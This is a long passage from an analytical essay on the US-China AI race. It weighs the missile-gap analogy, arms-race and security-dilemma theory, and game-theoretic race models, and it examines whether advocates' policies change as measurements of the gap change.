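Criticism like Wohlstetter's led to the Team B exercise. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outsiders under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes examine the agency's secret evidence and write a rival estimate. Team B thought that CIA analysts paid too much attention to Soviet hardware and too little to Soviet aims, and that they assumed Soviet leaders wanted to deter a war, as American leaders did. Team B concluded that the Soviets wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

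Many of Team B's specific claims were wrong or unsupported. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence that they had a new way to detect submarines without sound, but still suggested that they might have deployed one. In the 1980s the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since about the time Team B was writing. The Soviet military did plan seriously for fighting a nuclear war, as Team B's defenders can point out, but such plans are weak evidence that Soviet leaders wanted one.

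American estimates of Soviet strategic forces were too high around 1960, too low for much of the 1960s, and often too high again after that. Given this record, officials' worry about a rival does not by itself show whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

### Who compares AI with the missile gap

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who set up and led Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is among those who compare the AI race with the missile gap. He also told senators, in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), that AI could rival the agrarian and industrial revolutions. These views are consistent, because ICBMs were extremely important even though the missile gap was false.

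*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) counts the missile gap among "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is rushing too. Its other example is the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared a Nazi bomb, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 not to make a serious attempt. According to the article, the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew in 1942, not all sprints are mistaken, and not all mistaken ones do harm. It recommends gathering better intelligence about what the rival can do and intends to do.

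The article then criticises "frothier warnings about an 'AI gap' with China", citing the dominance of America and its allies in chip supply, high-impact research and talent. That was a good reply in 2022 to anyone who thought China was already ahead, but it is a weaker reply to the correct claim in 2026 that Chinese models are a few months behind.

*Do We Have an AI Gap?*, an article on the trade site Techstrong, calls the missile gap "a masterclass in narrative shaping", which makes it sound more deliberate than it was. Some politicians and officers exploited the gap, but most of the analysts who produced the numbers believed them, and some worked nights to check them. A modern missile gap would therefore probably also come from people who believed their own estimates.

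People who take the AI race seriously mostly ignore the comparison with the missile gap. In *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rosen (2026) describes a race that "continues to intensify" and could decide the future of innovation. He reports from a House hearing at which the chairman, John Moolenaar, called the smuggling of AI chips a pervasive threat. This suggests a reply to the critics, which is that anyone can download Kimi K3, while the missiles the Soviets were thought to have did not exist.

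### Where the comparison holds

In 1960, estimators disagreed about Soviet aims at least as much as about Soviet factories. Inlow reported that the agencies could not agree whether the Soviets wanted military superiority, a strong deterrent, or a modest missile force with more effort going into space. The Air Force inferred from Soviet doctrine and history that they wanted superiority, and based its forecasts on that. Similarly, in the debate about whether China is racing to AGI, people who agree about China's chips and models make very different predictions because they disagree about what its leaders want.

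Readers can also still easily mistake "could" for "will". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's warning that China might surpass the United States within a decade was mainly about what China could do. In a more recent missile example from the Arms Control Association, American intelligence said in 1999 that Iran "could test" an ICBM in the latter half of the next decade. Iran did not, but the statement was not strictly wrong, since it was only about what Iran could do.

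A third similarity is that both cases rely on extrapolation. The Air Force projected five years ahead from a factory's floor space and a learning curve. AI forecasters also extend trend lines, and different indexes lead to different conclusions about whether China will ever overtake the United States. A government that acted on only one of those trend lines would make much the same mistake as the Air Force.

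Many estimates of the AI gap also come from interested parties, as estimates of the missile gap did in 1960. But an interested party can still be right, as the Army and Navy were then.

Wohlstetter's complaint about ethnocentrism also applies. American laboratories concentrate on the most capable models, so Americans mostly compare those. If China cares more about factories, robots and cheap models that spread widely, this comparison could lead Americans to overestimate China in the area they measure and underestimate it elsewhere, much as the ICBM estimates did with the Soviet Union.

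### Where it breaks down

The largest difference from the missile gap is that outsiders can test AI models. No American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM, and the CIA had to reconstruct one from radar and radio signals. The American government's testing centre could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on problems it had chosen itself. Estimates of the AI gap still range from a little over one month to about eight. In August 1960 the highest forecast for mid-1963 was only 3.5 times the lowest, so the agencies agreed more closely than AI researchers do now, but all of their forecasts were too high.

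Bluffing is harder for the same reason. The Bulletin's article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who warned that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and frighten its rivals into copying them. Her warning holds for a demonstration or a private military system, but anyone can check a model that a laboratory has published. DeepSeek acknowledged trailing the frontier by three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, whereas Khrushchev never made a similar admission about his missiles.

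Believers in the missile gap also thought that America was behind or soon would be, when it was ahead, whereas most people who worry about AI say that America is ahead but its lead is shrinking. The measurements support the claim that America is ahead but are mixed on whether its lead is shrinking. Eric Schmidt's statement in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind China is closer to the missile gap claim, but no overall measure from 2026 supports it.

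Another difference is that AI know-how spreads. A new American model can help Chinese laboratories improve their own, whereas deploying a Minuteman missile did not help Soviet engineers build one. An unnecessary American sprint could therefore help China advance. In this respect, AI resembles the atomic bomb more than the missiles, since the Bulletin's article argues that the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets.

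Missiles also had a sensible stopping point, even if governments didn't always stop there. Once enough weapons could survive an attack and destroy the attacker, more of them added little, as Wohlstetter argued and as Soviet leaders apparently thought when they settled on 200. Nobody knows of a level of AI at which a country can stop worrying about its rival's. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage can therefore accept the whole history of the missile gap and still think a small lead in AI matters enormously. That history provides almost no evidence about premise 2 of the gap argument, that a lead brings lasting power.

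### Which premises it affects

The missile gap comparison is a weak criticism of premise 1, that a gap of a given size exists, when it is applied to models that anyone can test today. It is much stronger for things that outsiders can't see, such as unreleased models, stockpiles of smuggled chips and military AI. The Cipher Brief's article shifts the argument to such things when it says that the real gap "is not in the models" and that China can put its technology companies to work for its army tomorrow. That may be right, but no benchmark can confirm it, and anyone who makes the claim should distinguish what they have observed in China's army from what they have inferred from its capacity.

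Forecasts call for the same caution, because in 1960 the intelligence agencies were nearly right about how many missiles the Soviet Union had but very wrong about how many it would have three years later. A six-month lag measured by testing an existing model is a sounder basis for policy than a prediction of who will lead in 2029.

The missile gap bears most directly on premise 3, that the rival is pursuing the same lead. American estimators assumed that the Soviet Union wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as possible and would deploy its first model widely, but the Soviets chose to wait for a better one. Americans could make a similar mistake if they assume that China will put every chip it can get into a race for AGI. They could also make the opposite mistake, as they did in the 1960s, when they had learned that the Soviets were building few missiles and were slow to notice when the Soviets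 began building many.

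## Arms races, the security dilemma and self-fulfilling beliefs

The missile gap led the United States to arm against Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. Arming can also create a threat, if the other side arms in response. Some critics of race framing think this is the main danger with AI. If American efforts to widen the gap make China try harder, premise 4 of the gap argument fails, because the policy does not widen it. Both countries could also end up less safe.

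### Whether AI development is an arms race

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace gave a strict definition of an arms race. Under it, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent.

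Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found that AI spending did not meet it. By the estimate he used, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He cites a share of the budget rather than a growth rate, but the arithmetic supports his conclusion. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to increase its AI spending by $35 billion within a year, to eight times the previous level.

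American companies' investment in AI has grown much faster. But most of that money does not go to weapons, and analysts expected Chinese companies' spending to stay flat, so investment was not accelerating in both countries.

In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis objects to the word "arms" in "arms race". He calls AI a software tool that is hard to make lethal, and describes its development as mostly a business competition among dozens of companies. Revenue and market share measure success here better than a count of weapons would. His point about lethality is weaker now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview are so good at hacking, though most AI is still not a weapon.

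Other researchers keep the term "arms race" but define it more broadly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes quantitative arms races, in which countries build more of an existing weapon, from qualitative ones, in which they compete to develop a new technology. A qualitative race can cause a disaster without a war, for example if a germ escapes from a weapons laboratory. This concept fits the fears about AI much better than Wallace's definition does. Scharre also accepts a looser sense of the term, borrowed from biology, for armies that automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed.

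Wallace's condition about domestic causes is still useful. The historian Lawrence Freedman similarly describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real need does, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). If American companies build data centres mainly because they expect profits, Chinese restraint would hardly slow them. An agreement between the two governments would then have to bind the companies too.

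### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes AI better than "arms race" does. The dilemma, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article, is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. The scholar Charles Glaser pointed out that this isn't obviously bad, since making a rival less secure may deter it. The harm comes when the rival responds. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered though neither side gained much.

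Scharre worries mainly about speed. If one army lets machines decide when to fire, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, until events move too fast for anyone to stop. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets in a similar way. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly, but there is no regulator with the power to pause a war.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition because a model that finds software flaws helps its owners both repair their own systems and break into other people's. Software makers used Mythos Preview for defence, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a means of attack.

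Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* described two ways of understanding a rival. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Firmness frightens the rival into arming, and reassurance calms it. Proponents of this model often cite the years before 1914. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it and firmness holds it back, as many people think it would have held back Hitler.

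The same six-month American lead calls for opposite policies under the spiral and deterrence models, and measuring the gap more accurately would not settle which model applies. Under the spiral model, a longer lead would look to China like preparation for domination, so the United States should offer limits and inspections. A shorter lead might tempt China to use force under the deterrence model, so the United States should tighten chip controls and speed up AI development.

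The choice depends on how likely each model is and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose showing restraint to an aggressor would do three times as much harm as provoking a frightened rival. Restraint is then better only if the chance that China is an aggressor is below 25 percent.

A government can also be firm about some things and reassuring about others. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States kept aiming missiles at the Soviet Union but also told it about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They suggest sharing AI safety research for the same reason, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

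Historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies found that rapid arming and war tend to occur together. Later studies found no increase in the risk of war from brief bursts of arming, and one found no increase from nuclear build-ups or from races between bitter rivals. Since the United States and China are rivals with nuclear weapons, the average arms race is probably a poor guide to what they will do.

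### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker, wrote the best-known equations for the spiral. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' quantities of arms, then for two equal countries

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is a grievance that makes it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. With *k* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, if both countries have *x* arms, their arms stop growing when 0.4*x* − 0.5*x* + 1 = 0, so *x* = 10.

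Now suppose each country overestimates the other's arms. The error has the same effect as a larger *k*.

| Both overestimate by | *k* in effect | Arms settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 17 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 50 |
| 30% | 0.52 | no limit |

If both countries overestimate by 25 percent, *k* reaches *a*, the burden of arms no longer outweighs the fear, and arms grow without limit. If only one country overestimates, by 30 percent, arms still settle, but at about 24 for that country and 21 for the other, more than double what each would have without the mistake.

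Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, but people sometimes do stop to think. American agencies overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by far more than 30 percent, yet the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Richardson's model leaves out budgets, better intelligence and negotiation. It also rules out the deterrence model, because with a positive *k* one country's arms can never persuade the other to give up.

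For AI, the most serious omission is copying. When a Chinese laboratory distills an American model, Chinese capability rises because American capability rose, even if nobody in Beijing is afraid. The two countries' AI could therefore improve in step without a spiral of fear, so their parallel progress is weak evidence of one.

### Races in which cutting corners helps

In Richardson's model, weapons are dangerous only to other people. Many researchers fear that advanced AI could be a disaster for everyone, including the country that builds it, so their models include a choice about safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, and the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team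 gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the loss is ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the two are equal, at

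s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
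| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance. A large lead is good for everyone in this model, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a country well ahead has room to be careful.

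The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck matter too. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where *m* is how decisive a lead is. A side that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. Making capabilities public is then more dangerous than letting each side know only its own if *m* is high, above about 6 in their main example. At lower values it is safer, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less.

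Public tests of American and Chinese models provide this kind of information. They probably do more good than harm if a six-month lead matters little, but could make a race worse if such a lead is decisive. People who disagree about premise 2 of the gap argument, that a lead brings lasting power, should therefore disagree about how much to publish.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s. The cases show how the model works but hardly test it, because there is only one for each prediction. The missile case also fits the model badly, because building 1,000 missiles is a quantitative race by the paper's own definition, and the model is not about quantitative races.

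Models of this sort differ on whether a wider gap is safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard in a moderately hostile competition leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford's work a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. If that is right, a policy that lengthens the American lead but worsens relations with China could make a disaster more likely. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the work on public information, warns against relying too much on any one model, including its authors' own.

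Some evidence suggests that people behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race and could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that convincing a country it is behind could make it more reckless, but the experiment is only modest evidence about governments, which have advisers, laws and far more to lose than players in a game.

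### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would also have that power at home, which could end American democracy.

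This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner and to the USCC's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. It does not apply to people who want a lead for more ordinary reasons, such as selling more AI or fixing software before someone attacks it. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. In their example, both countries get a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

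Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, which requires very little trust. But this result depends on valuing racing alone at only 2. If it were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would hold back. At 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however much the United States trusted China. The disagreement is therefore about how much racing alone would be worth.

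Another of their examples shows how a government could persuade itself to race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one from 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

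*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the size of the gap in a similar model. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. In a simplified version, a country certain to win has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, which is worse than nobody building superintelligence once *C* exceeds about 5.7.

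Trust is only one of four situations the model produces. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. When the two countries are nearly level and fear catastrophe less, racing is the only stable outcome. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which is roughly what American opponents of a slowdown expect China to do. The paper cites rising public concern about AI as a reason to think a pause is becoming more plausible, but concern among voters and researchers is only indirect evidence of what the two governments believe. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

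Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe it would win a war. A government might still risk an attack if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries already have reason to fight.

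These warnings are not fully independent, because Leonard Dung co-wrote Rendall's paper, Roussel's paper and *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The last of these also argues that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

If trust is the problem, the two countries need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman note that arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see a country's secrets. They expect superintelligence to be an easier case because satellites can detect huge data centres and a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second claim looks doubtful in 2026, since companies train their best models for ordinary customers and then use the same models to speed up their own research. An inspector might find nothing that was clearly a superintelligence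 project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Less than two months after his advertisement about winning the AI war, Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a country seeking lasting dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it would be destroyed in return.

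Sabotage could start with spying, then escalate to secretly corrupting training data or model weights, to open cyberattacks on data centres' cooling and power, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, because data centres above ground can't withstand missiles and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. They want governments to agree on what would trigger each step, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

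They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the most dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify a promise to stop. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China could see it from space and would not quietly accept it. In their view, superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", so the United States could make itself less safe by widening its lead too far.

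The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in two ways. First, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, and a Chinese official would struggle to say when this became a bid for dominance. Second, sabotage is a milder penalty than nuclear retaliation. Suppose China had an 80 percent chance of noticing a secret American project and then an 80 percent chance of disabling it. The project would fail 64 percent of the time. A nuclear attacker facing a 64 percent chance of retaliation risks losing its cities, while a government whose AI project is sabotaged loses money and time and can try again. To deter a determined government, its rival would have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which brings back the danger of war.

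*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual sabotage as a possible default but says it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. The precedents it cites include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of the German one. Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and Germany was at war with the Allies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

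Spying and minor sabotage between AI powers are quite likely and might delay a reckless project, but they are much less likely to reliably stop one. A government that expected sabotage might also hide its work, which would make an agreement with inspections harder to reach.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American officials say there is a race and spend accordingly, China sees the spending as a threat and responds, and the response makes the officials seem right. The Bennett School's collection similarly warns that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

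For the belief in a race to fulfill itself, Chinese leaders would have to change their plans because of what Americans say or do. So far there is little sign that talk alone has changed their plans for AGI. China issued its AI+ Initiative, which emphasizes adoption, a month after the White House published the AI Action Plan. Chinese officials had presumably drafted most of it before they saw the American plan, so the timing is weak evidence by itself. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which they had more time to adjust, was still noncommittal about AGI. Two years after the USCC called for an AGI Manhattan Project, China has no visible equivalent.

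American actions have had a clearer effect, especially on China's crash programme in chips. China was subsidising its chip industry long before the export controls of 2022, which sped up the effort.

The belief may have had a stronger effect on the American side. China's 2017 plan was mostly about using AI, but many Americans took it as a bid for supremacy, and their alarm contributed to the commission and the controls that followed. This fits the spiral model fairly well, because American fear led to measures that gave China a reason to be afraid. Supporters of the deterrence model can answer that China did state in the plan that it wanted to lead the world, and that Americans were right to take this seriously.

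Talk of a race has also not ruled out cooperation. The US and Chinese governments held their first AI Dialogue in the same month that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins".

Ordinary people don't seem to see as stark a choice between competition and cooperation as the slogans suggest. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans, some of whom had first been shown different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Many respondents supported both spending more on military AI and cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race. But public opinion affects policy slowly, and officials who hear about the race every day may respond differently.

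Wording can still matter a little, especially when a government is trying to reassure its rival. When an offer of restraint comes with a promise to stay ahead, as Amodei's did, the rival will find it hard to tell from a tactic. But dropping the word "race" while keeping the chip controls would probably change little in Beijing.

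## Whether gap arguments can be shown wrong

Critics of race framing suspect that its supporters recommend the same policies regardless of the latest measurement of the gap. Since January 2025, public measurements have made the gap look sometimes small and sometimes large, so anyone can test this suspicion by comparing what supporters concluded each time.

### Popper's test

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. He traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he compared Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed an eclipse that year could have found that it didn't. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown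 it and another who risks his life to save the child. Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. No behaviour could count against the theory, so its many successes gave it little support.

Popper thought that observations can't give much support to an unfalsifiable claim, because no observation could have contradicted it. He didn't think such claims were always false or meaningless.

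"China trails by eight months" can be shown wrong, provided the speaker specifies the models, the tests and the date. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro could have shown a gap of two months, as DeepSeek's own results did. "AI is a race" is a frame, a way of organising claims. If Chinese laboratories publish their models, someone using this frame can call it a bid for market share. If the laboratories stop publishing, the same person can call it a sign that they are hiding a breakthrough.

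The space race was also a frame, but everyone could see when someone had reached the Moon. Arbel and Tokson point out that the AI race has no such moment. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article by the research firm Rhodium Group, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would mean. Until someone defines winning, no observation can show that a country has failed to win. The Trump officials who want the world to run on American technology do have a definition, so sales figures could prove them wrong.

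Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos thought it was often reasonable to keep a framework after one bad result and adjust the assumptions around it. He judged a framework by whether the adjustments led to new predictions that came true or only explained away old failures. That is probably a fairer standard for race framing than asking for a single observation that would refute it.

### The insensitivity charge

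One objection to gap arguments is that the advocate recommends the same policy however many months America is ahead or behind. If America is behind, it must go faster to catch up; if it is level, to pull ahead; and if it is ahead, to stay there. If so, the advocate could leave out premise 1, the size of the gap, without changing the conclusion.

Two published criticisms come close to the insensitivity charge, which is that too many different measurements support one policy. Transformer calls "beating China" an "all-purpose catchphrase" in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, but its complaint is that one claim supports too many policies. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth something "on the margin", but object that race framing turns such benefits into "categorical imperatives", meaning duties that hold whatever the circumstances. Neither Transformer nor Arbel and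 Tokson track what a single advocate recommends as the measurements change.

### How advocates responded to five readings

DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look small in January 2025. David Sacks said the model proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's safety reporting rules. A Brookings commentary argued that scarcity had made Chinese companies more inventive, and that the United States should outcompete them through domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate.

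Kimi K3 made the gap look small again in July 2026. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. About a week later, the British and American testing institutes found K3 far behind at hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Sacks then wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. He said that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if unreleased ones were counted, and that Trump's light regulation was working.

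Sacks's use of K3 is the clearest support for the charge that gap arguments can't be shown wrong. Within about a week, he cited it first as a warning and then as reassurance, and recommended light regulation both times. He also called the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic the best indicator of who was leading. That measure favors companies that sell access to their models over those that give them away.

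Sacks could reply that "how you lose" means regulation would make the United States lose the race in future, which is consistent with its being ahead today. His claim would then be premise 4, that regulation shrinks the lead. But K3 is poor evidence for that, because a strong Chinese model could appear whether or not American rules slow American companies down.

Others drew different lessons from K3. Constantin reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wanted a congressional investigation and questioned America's $1 trillion of AI spending. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that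 a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since everyone else could still use the models. The size of the gap can hardly have determined all these recommendations.

There is too little evidence of how people responded to the two spring readings to test anyone's argument. China Daily later used the AI Index to show that China was catching up, and The Decoder questioned CAISI's motives, but neither was arguing for an American policy. Trump said "We're leading China" when he put off an order on AI in the same month as CAISI's verdict, but he doesn't seem to have been responding to the verdict.

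| Reading | Who responded | Policy they favored | Change of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Sacks | Lighter regulation | None |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Brookings | Investment and light regulation | None known |
| AI Index, April 2026 | No clear case | | |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No clear case | | |
| Kimi K3's release, July 2026 | Sacks | Light regulation | None |
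| Kimi K3's release, July 2026 | Khosla | Different immigration policy | None known |
| Kimi K3's release, July 2026 | Marcus | Congressional investigation | None known |
| Kimi K3's release, July 2026 | Trump and Bessent | Blocking or sanctioning Chinese models | None known |
| Hacking test of K3, July 2026 | Sacks | Light regulation | New view of the gap, same policy |

Some advocates have changed their policies, though apparently for other reasons. Amodei moved from opposing a pause to calling for a slowdown, partly because AI was advancing so fast. Eric Schmidt had said that America was falling behind, and Alexandr Wang had advertised the need to win the AI war, but they later co-wrote a paper against a bid for dominance. So an advocate who thinks America is behind doesn't always recommend a sprint.

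### Export controls under a wide gap and a narrow one

Advocates of chip export controls have cited both Chinese success and Chinese failure as support for them. After DeepSeek released R1, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to conclude that the controls were futile. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) said that R1 revealed gaps in the early rules and that America should strengthen them. The paper noted that the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took about another year to correct it. Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) also took the view that the controls survived R1.

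Others support the controls because China is far behind. David Feith told Congress, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, in significant part because of the controls. An Asia Society article, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, calls the view that the controls have backfired "exactly backward".

Opponents of the export controls can also use either reading of the gap. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the controls had accelerated China's efforts to close the gap. Nvidia cites America's lead as a reason to sell chips to China.

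| | Keep or tighten controls | Loosen controls or rely on them less |
|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | RAND, Foundation for American Innovation | Brookings, ITIF |
| China is far behind | Hudson Institute, Asia Society | Nvidia |

The table makes the debate look less substantive than it is, because Feith was comparing chips and RAND was discussing a model. Someone could consistently believe that controls have kept Chinese chips far behind while loopholes have kept Chinese models close, but they should say when they expect the models to start falling behind too.

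Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang came close to doing so in January 2025. They wrote that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. They said the real test would come when Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand data centres filled before the restrictions. Nearly two years later, Chinese models have not clearly fallen further behind. This is weak evidence against the controls, but because of smuggling, rented computing power and licensed sales, the test Heim and Huang had in mind has not yet taken place.

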